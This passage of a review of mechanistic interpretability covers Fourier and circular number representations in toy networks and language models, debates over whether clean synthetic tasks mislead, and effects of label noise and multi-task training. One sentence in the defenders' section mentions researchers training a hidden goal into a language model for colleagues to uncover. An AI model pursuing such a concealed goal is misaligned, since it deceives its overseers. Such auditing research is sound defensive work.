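Many neurons fit all three descriptions. A neuron that responds when a sum ends in 5 follows a rule about the result, belongs to the last-digit path, and marks one part of the circle with period 10. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 covers one stretch of a longer wave. Waves produce such neurons automatically, as with the approximate cosets in modular addition, so finding them doesn't show that the model uses rules instead of waves.

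*Pre-Trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou et al., 2024) had already described the two paths in terms of waves. It found that long waves approximate the size of the answer, while short ones determine properties such as whether it is even. The studies agree more on how the work is divided than on which layers do it. Zhou and colleagues attributed the short-wave work mainly to attention, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark found that feedforward layers do most of the computation.

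The disagreement is about how systematic the rules are. If a model adds angles on a circle with period 10, its neurons should together cover every last digit, whereas a collection of unrelated rules could miss some. Some features in Claude 3.5 Haiku respond to numbers that begin with particular digits, which waves don't describe.

### Months, weekdays and a shared addition mechanism

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction from modular addition more directly in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February. The model represents the months in a circle, but it does not reach the answer by moving six places around it.

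They located a small set of directions in layer 18 that holds the result, and copied its contents from one prompt to another. Copying from 6 + 8 into a question about months usually produced February. Copying from the August question into an ordinary sum produced 14. Across all month questions, the copied result gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time. The extra 100 would be expected if the model stores the answer mainly on circles with periods of up to 100, where 14 and 114 fall at the same point.

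The copied results also distinguished 9 from 21, which a circle with 12 positions could not do because both numbers mean September. In 63% of the cases where the model gave the wrong month, copying still revealed the correct sum. Many errors therefore arise when the model converts the sum to a month, a step that Feucht and colleagues did not explain.

Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18 do much of the addition. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that layer's feedforward part cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with the same period.

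These neurons also suggest how Llama gets around the limit on combining two numbers in one step. Each one multiplies two weighted sums:

$$\text{activation} = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot h)\,(u \cdot h),$$

where $h$ is the neuron's input, $g$ and $u$ are its weights, and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. On questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons read one number mainly through $g$ and the other mainly through $u$. The multiplication can then combine them directly, as the Clock requires.

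One neuron in the period-5 group shows how the three accounts are compatible. On questions about hours, its $g$ part responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its $u$ part responds when the number of added hours leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5, so the neuron detects cases such as six hours after 15:00. This condition is both a rule about the inputs and an entry in an addition table for remainders. The neuron's output is an arrow on the period-5 circle, and the arrows from the whole group add up to the position of the answer.

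This is the best evidence so far that the accounts describe one mechanism at different levels. The evidence is less complete for ordinary sums, where all 28 neurons read both numbers through both $g$ and $u$. Feucht and colleagues could also change the model's answers by moving the result around the circles, but they had to make the circles ten times their natural size. Goodfire, the company behind much of the work, acknowledges in its summary, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, that this leaves the explanation incomplete. The detailed results cover only one model and only questions that count forwards.

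### Why the periods are 2, 5 and 10

The small networks used different frequencies in different training runs, but language models repeatedly use periods of 2, 5 and 10. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found these periods in the number vectors of every language model they examined, and also in a count of how often each number appears in text. A period of 10 in a model's number vectors is therefore not enough to show that the model has learned anything about last digits.

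They used a stricter test, in which a linear probe must read the remainder of a number after division by $T$. Their score, $\kappa$, is the same as Garg's share of headroom, with random guessing as the floor. They trained several networks with about 300 million parameters on the same text:

| Network | Peaks at 2, 5 and 10 | $\kappa$ for $T=2$ | $\kappa$ for $T=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| transformer | yes | 96% | 85% |
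| Gated DeltaNet (a recurrent network) | yes | 95% | 78% |
| LSTM | yes | chance | chance |
| transformer trained on text with randomly replaced numbers | yes | chance | chance |

The LSTM's average vectors for different last digits were far apart, but the vectors for numbers with the same last digit varied so much that the groups overlapped. Fu and colleagues criticize earlier work, including that of Nanda and colleagues, for inferring modular structure from peaks. This criticism applies to peaks as evidence, but Nanda and colleagues also removed the waves and measured how much worse the model performed, and Kantamneni and Tegmark tested their helix by intervening on the model.

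Probes recovered remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly from larger models, with up to 671 billion parameters. This shows that the representation is common in much larger models, but it doesn't show that they add in the same way as Llama 3.1 8B. Both the peaks and the probe scores grew smoothly during training on text, without the sudden change seen in grokking.

Splitting numbers into tokens can turn ordinary addition into modular addition. Suppose that each token holds three digits. Then each token of the answer is

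$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \text{carry}) \bmod 1000,$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the matching tokens of the two numbers. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, split in this way. The networks learned clear waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and the probes were nearly perfect, whichever of two training methods the researchers used.

But when every number and answer fitted into one token, so that nothing wrapped around, the frequencies varied with the training method and the random starting weights, and the probes stayed near chance. With one method, one run grokked and the other never generalized. Zhou and colleagues had found that models trained from scratch on addition used only long waves and were less accurate, and that giving them number vectors from a pretrained model fixed this. Splitting numbers into several tokens seems to be another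 way to make a network learn the short waves.

The number system determines which periods are useful. When Fu and colleagues trained networks to add in base 15, the probes could read remainders for 3, 5 and 15 instead. In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes did no better than chance. The researchers attribute the difference to 10 and 15 being products of two different primes, which lets the network divide the problem into two smaller ones, whereas 16 is a power of 2.

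## Whether clean tasks produce unusually clean mechanisms

After finding circular representations in small models, researchers looked for them in language models and found them there too. But Llama 3.1 8B answers questions about months by doing ordinary addition and then converting the result, a method nobody had predicted from networks trained on modular addition. Results like this add to an older worry that small models trained on synthetic tasks have neater mechanisms than other networks.

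### The case against clean tasks

The worry can be written as an argument:

1. Synthetic tasks have short exact solutions, which a person can write down before looking inside the network.
2. Researchers choose tasks, and publish networks, that come apart neatly.
3. Methods developed on such networks may find only the kind of structure their designers expected.
4. Success with these networks therefore says little about networks trained on data that no short program generates.

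Critics object most strongly to the tasks' short solutions. People use neural networks for problems they don't know how to program, so if a researcher can easily guess the mechanism, the problem hardly needed a network. The failures that matter in advanced systems are also unlikely to come from mechanisms that simple. On this view, the hard part of interpretability is coming up with the right hypothesis, which is much like writing a program to match observed behaviour, and toy tasks remove that difficulty.

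The critics also complain that papers rarely explain why they study one task and not another, so a neat result may be a rare success among many unreported attempts. They add that the work takes a great deal of expert labour and has produced few tools that beat ordinary engineering methods. They accept that Nanda and colleagues left little room for doubt about how their modular addition network works, but they object to treating that result as progress on the networks people worry about.

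Even when a task has a short solution, it can be hard to recognise in the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025) gives the strategy networks use for modular addition as an example of one that researchers understood only in retrospect. Othello-GPT uses hundreds of specialised neurons to find legal moves, even though the rules of Othello fit in a paragraph.

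When researchers report on every network they trained, their results support the suspicion that the neat examples are selected. Only about a third of Zhong and colleagues' successful one-layer transformers had circular number vectors, and Wu and colleagues' proofs worked well for only about half of their permutation networks. These figures also show that a clean task often produces a network that current methods can't fully explain.

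Multiplication modulo a prime is the best example of a method finding only the kind of structure it is designed to detect. Fourier analysis showed no simple structure in a network trained on this task until Nguyen listed the numbers in a different order, so the network was cleaner than it first looked.

Whether findings from small networks hold in large ones is the hardest part of the argument to assess. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review, warns that findings from toy models may not apply directly to large networks. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that the field has no coherent theory of when a mechanism found in one model should occur in another. Without such a theory, neither critics nor defenders can predict which findings will hold in larger models.

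### What defenders reply

One defense of small models is that they allow controlled comparisons. A researcher can change one thing and retrain, as Chawla and colleagues did in MetaOthello when they changed only the names of the squares. It is impractical to retrain a frontier language model dozens of times to see what a single change does.

Wrong explanations are also quick to refute. The nonlinear account of the Othello board lasted about a year, and the rival accounts of permutation networks appeared within two years of each other. But the first accounts were wrong or incomplete even though the researchers knew the correct output for every input, so an equally persuasive account of a language model deserves less trust.

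Sharkey and colleagues compare well-studied networks to the fruit flies and mice that many biology laboratories study so that they can check one another's results. A good candidate would need little compute, be open, represent many systems and be available in several trained copies. They think the modular addition transformer meets only some of these conditions. They also warn that if the field studies only small models, it may reward methods that fail in the settings that matter for safety.

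Some ideas from small models also apply to large ones. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), inspired by work on modular arithmetic, found circular representations of weekdays and months in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Both models could answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, although they failed at modular addition posed in plain numbers. GPT-2 had the circles too but could not answer the questions, so a circle does not show that a model can do the arithmetic. The model that Feucht and colleagues studied had the same kind of representation as the small models but did not use their algorithm.

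Warnings have also carried over, since the problem Friedman and colleagues found in simplified bracket networks appeared in their models of computer code too.

Several researchers who value this kind of work want every result checked on models that people use. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) defends the field against its sceptics but urges it to analyse problems that matter, not only toy problems chosen to show off a method. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the company's team moved away from complete reverse engineering after disappointing progress. The team still allows curiosity-driven projects, but it limits the exploration, ideally to two weeks, and then looks for an objective task on which to test the insight. It counts the linear representation of the board in Othello models among the field's successes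 at finding things nobody had thought to look for.

Google DeepMind also points out that researchers no longer need a small model to have a known answer. Researchers have trained a hidden goal into a language model and asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it. This provides a less complete answer than a compiled network does, because the researchers know which goal they trained in but not how the model represents or pursues it.

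### The cases side by side

| Case | Ground truth available | Main finding | Strongest causal test | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello | board and legal moves | a linear map of "mine", "yours" and "empty" | editing a disc changes the predicted moves to match | how the network computes flips is mostly unexplained |
| Chess | board and legal moves, but not good strategy | board and player skill are readable | deleting a piece makes most moves legal on the edited board | an opponent can force illegal moves |
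| Taxi routes | street map | a direction for nearly every intersection after training on random walks | swapping two directions redirects 93% of moves | signals for different intersections interfere on long routes |
| Modular addition | every sum | waves at a few frequencies | removing ten directions makes the network worse than guessing | accounts differ on how networks combine the waves |
| Permutations | every product | neurons that test for cosets | reversing one input's sign reduces accuracy to 0%, while reversing both leaves it at 100% | proofs fail for about half the networks |
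| Formal languages | state and legal next symbols | short programs for many networks | the program still matches after the method cuts most connections | decompilation fails on five networks that generalize perfectly |
| Hidden Markov processes | ideal beliefs | beliefs are readable from the residual stream | none in the main study | the last layer can lack distinctions that earlier layers hold |
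| Compiled networks | the mechanism itself | some methods recover known circuits better than others | swapping activations changes the output as the program predicts | training can change the compiled mechanism |
| Arithmetic in language models | every sum | number helices and circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 | copying a sum into a question about months changes the answer | part of the calculation for ordinary sums is unexplained |

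Researchers knew the mechanism in advance only for the compiled networks. In the other rows, the quality of the ground truth is a poor guide to how complete the explanation is. Researchers know the full table for both permutations and modular addition, but their explanations cover fewer of the networks trained on permutations.

### Five ways to be clean

"Clean" covers several features of a task and its training, and researchers have varied most of them separately:

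- A small closed set of inputs lets researchers check every case. When Friedman and colleagues moved to new nesting patterns in the open-ended bracket task, their simplified networks stopped matching the originals.
- Most of these networks learn one task. The MetaOthello networks learned two sets of rules, and linear probes could still read a board for each game.
- Modular addition is highly symmetrical, because adding 1 to either input always moves the answer one step around the circle. When Fu and colleagues trained networks on sums that never wrapped around, the frequencies varied from run to run and the probes stayed near chance.
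- The labels are normally free of errors. Wang and colleagues mislabelled a tenth of the training pairs, and weight decay determined whether the network learned the rule, the errors or both.
- Training is often long and uses weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not generalize without some form of regularization, though the division network of Power and colleagues eventually did.

The result on symmetry is the most suggestive, because a task that looks just as simple produced a much less regular network. Symmetry was not the only difference between the tasks, though, since the sums that wrapped around also used several tokens per number.

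### Adding wrong answers

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, measured how errors in the labels affect the structure inside a network. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 500 neurons to add modulo 97, using half the table, and in their main example replaced 35% of the training answers with random ones. For each neuron they computed how far its weights concentrate on a few frequencies. If $\hat u_k$ is the strength of frequency $k$ in a set of weights, the measure is

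$$\text{IPR} = \frac{\sum_k |\hat u_k|^4}{\left(\sum_k |\hat u_k|^2\right)^2}.$$

It has its lowest value, 1/97 here, when all frequencies are equally strong, and it is much higher when one frequency dominates.

Without regularization, the network got nearly all unseen pairs right and also memorized nearly all the wrong answers in its training data. Its neurons fell into two groups, strongly periodic ones and the rest. When Doshi and colleagues removed neurons one at a time, starting with the least periodic, the network stopped reproducing the wrong answers but still added correctly. Starting with the most periodic had the opposite effect. The network had still learned the Fourier algorithm, and it used a second set of neurons to memorize the errors.

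With enough weight decay, nearly all the neurons became periodic, and the network gave the true sums even for pairs mislabelled in its training data. Dropout had a similar effect. Batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's output, could also make the network give the true sums for these pairs. But it left the memorizing neurons in place and reduced their output, so two networks can behave alike even when one looks much tidier inside.

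Wang and colleagues found a similar separation during training. The correctly labelled pairs accounted for most of the growth in the strongly periodic neurons, and the mislabelled pairs contributed almost nothing.

These experiments may understate the harm noise does, because random errors are an easy kind of noise. They have no pattern, so a network can only memorize them one by one, whereas errors in natural data often follow rules. The main network of Doshi and colleagues also squared its neurons' inputs, which suits the Fourier solution especially well. In one-layer transformers, weight decay again increased the share of periodic neurons, but dropout mostly prevented learning and batch normalization did not make the networks ignore the errors.

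The networks without regularization still developed periodic neurons, so weight decay was not necessary for that structure. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) likewise reports that simple networks can grok modular addition without weight decay and still concentrate on a few frequencies, though it calls these results very superficial. In these simple networks, weight decay seems to do more to remove structure outside the algorithm than to produce the algorithm.

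### Joining two mechanisms

A network trained on a single operation never has to combine skills as a language model does. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer on a task that needs two mechanisms at once. Each input assigns numbers to some of 12 variables and then asks for a sum modulo 59. For example, given b = 17 and a = 42, the network might have to work out b + 19. The sum can contain two variables, one variable and a number, or only numbers.

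The network solves the example as follows:

1. In the first layer, each assigned number attends to the variable just before it, so the position holding 17 now also carries the label "b". The equals sign collects the two items to be added, b and 19.
2. In the second layer, the equals sign attends to the number whose label matches, 17, and to 19 itself.
3. Attention adds the vectors for 17 and 19, and the feedforward layer turns the result into 36.

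The feedforward layer receives nearly the same input whether the question is b + 19 or 17 + 19. Exoo and colleagues also ran the addition part separately, giving it the vectors for every pair of numbers. It got all but two of the 3,481 pairs right (99.94%). Its neurons respond to sums of waves, as in other networks trained on modular addition.

The training data left out about 30% of the number pairs in every form and never used certain variables in one of the two positions. The network correctly answered 99.4% of questions with the missing pairs and 99.6% of those with variables in new positions. These results are hard to explain unless the two mechanisms work together on combinations absent from training.

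The network learned to add plain numbers before it learned to look up variables, and the lookup then appeared within about 100 steps, around step 5,300. But until about step 15,000, the network handled one variable badly in a position that training had excluded. Someone who examined it at step 10,000 would have found much the same two-part mechanism and could easily have missed the exception. A second run had a similar gap with a different variable.

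This is good evidence that combining two tasks doesn't necessarily make their mechanisms less clean. However, Exoo and colleagues made the network easier to interpret by removing the biases, the first feedforward layer and layer normalization, the component that prevented decompilation of five formal-language networks. Their detailed analysis covers one training run, and the network learned two-variable sums reliably only when they were at least about a fifth as common in training as sums of plain numbers.

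The results are less tidy in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (Xu, 2026). Xu trained two-layer transformers to add and multiply modulo 97 at the same time, with shared layers and a separate output for each operation. Some also computed $x^2 + y^2$. The networks learned all their tasks at every non-zero weight decay tested, but never without weight decay. With two tasks, learning took about 13,000 steps at the strongest weight decay and about 98,000 at the weakest non-zero one.

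Accuracy collapsed when Xu compressed the individual weight matrices, removed the smallest weights or rescaled all the weights by 5%, even though the overall path of the weights during training was simple enough for four to eight directions to capture. A solution spread this widely across the weights would be hard to break into parts. Showing that the mixture of tasks caused this would require the same tests on matched single-task networks.

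Xu also reports that the weights of the different outputs are almost orthogonal, and takes this to mean that the network separates its tasks. But the weights were almost orthogonal throughout training, as large unrelated matrices normally are, so this is weak evidence about what the network learned. The measurements also don't show whether the network uses one set of waves for addition and another for multiplication.

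### When clean data make a network harder to read

Clean tasks can also make mechanisms harder to interpret. If a network can succeed by memorizing, training doesn't favor features that it could reuse on new inputs, which people find easiest to recognise. *Understanding RL Vision* uses the term "diversity hypothesis" for the idea that interpretable features tend to appear only where the training data vary enough.

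The evidence comes from convolutional networks that learned to play CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The researchers trained the networks on between 100 and 100,000 levels. Two of the researchers judged whether each network's features responded consistently to the same objects and affected its predictions in a sensible way. On average, they found 20% of the features interpretable with 100 levels and 84% with 100,000. Most of the rise came after 1,000 levels. Over the whole range, the networks went from completing 63% of unseen levels to completing 99%.

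The ratings are noisy, ranging from 4% to 53% for the networks trained on 100 levels, and the raters could sometimes guess how many levels a network had seen. *Understanding RL Vision* calls its hypothesis highly unproven. Adding variety to the game's pictures did not make the low-level features easier to visualize, perhaps because the network could still win by recognising a few small patterns of pixels.

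The taxi networks fit the hypothesis. Random walks take far more routes through the city than shortest paths do, and the network trained on this more artificial data was easier to read. Random Othello games are also more varied than championship games, though the network trained on them had far more games to learn from. These synthetic datasets are varied enough that the network has to keep track of a state.

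A small addition table offers much less variety, and a network can memorize its training pairs. The waves the network learns can also be harder to interpret than those in language models, where waves with periods of 2 and 10 correspond to whether a number is even and what its last digit is. A wave that goes around the circle 35 times in 113 steps is just as regular, but it doesn't correspond to a number property with a common name.
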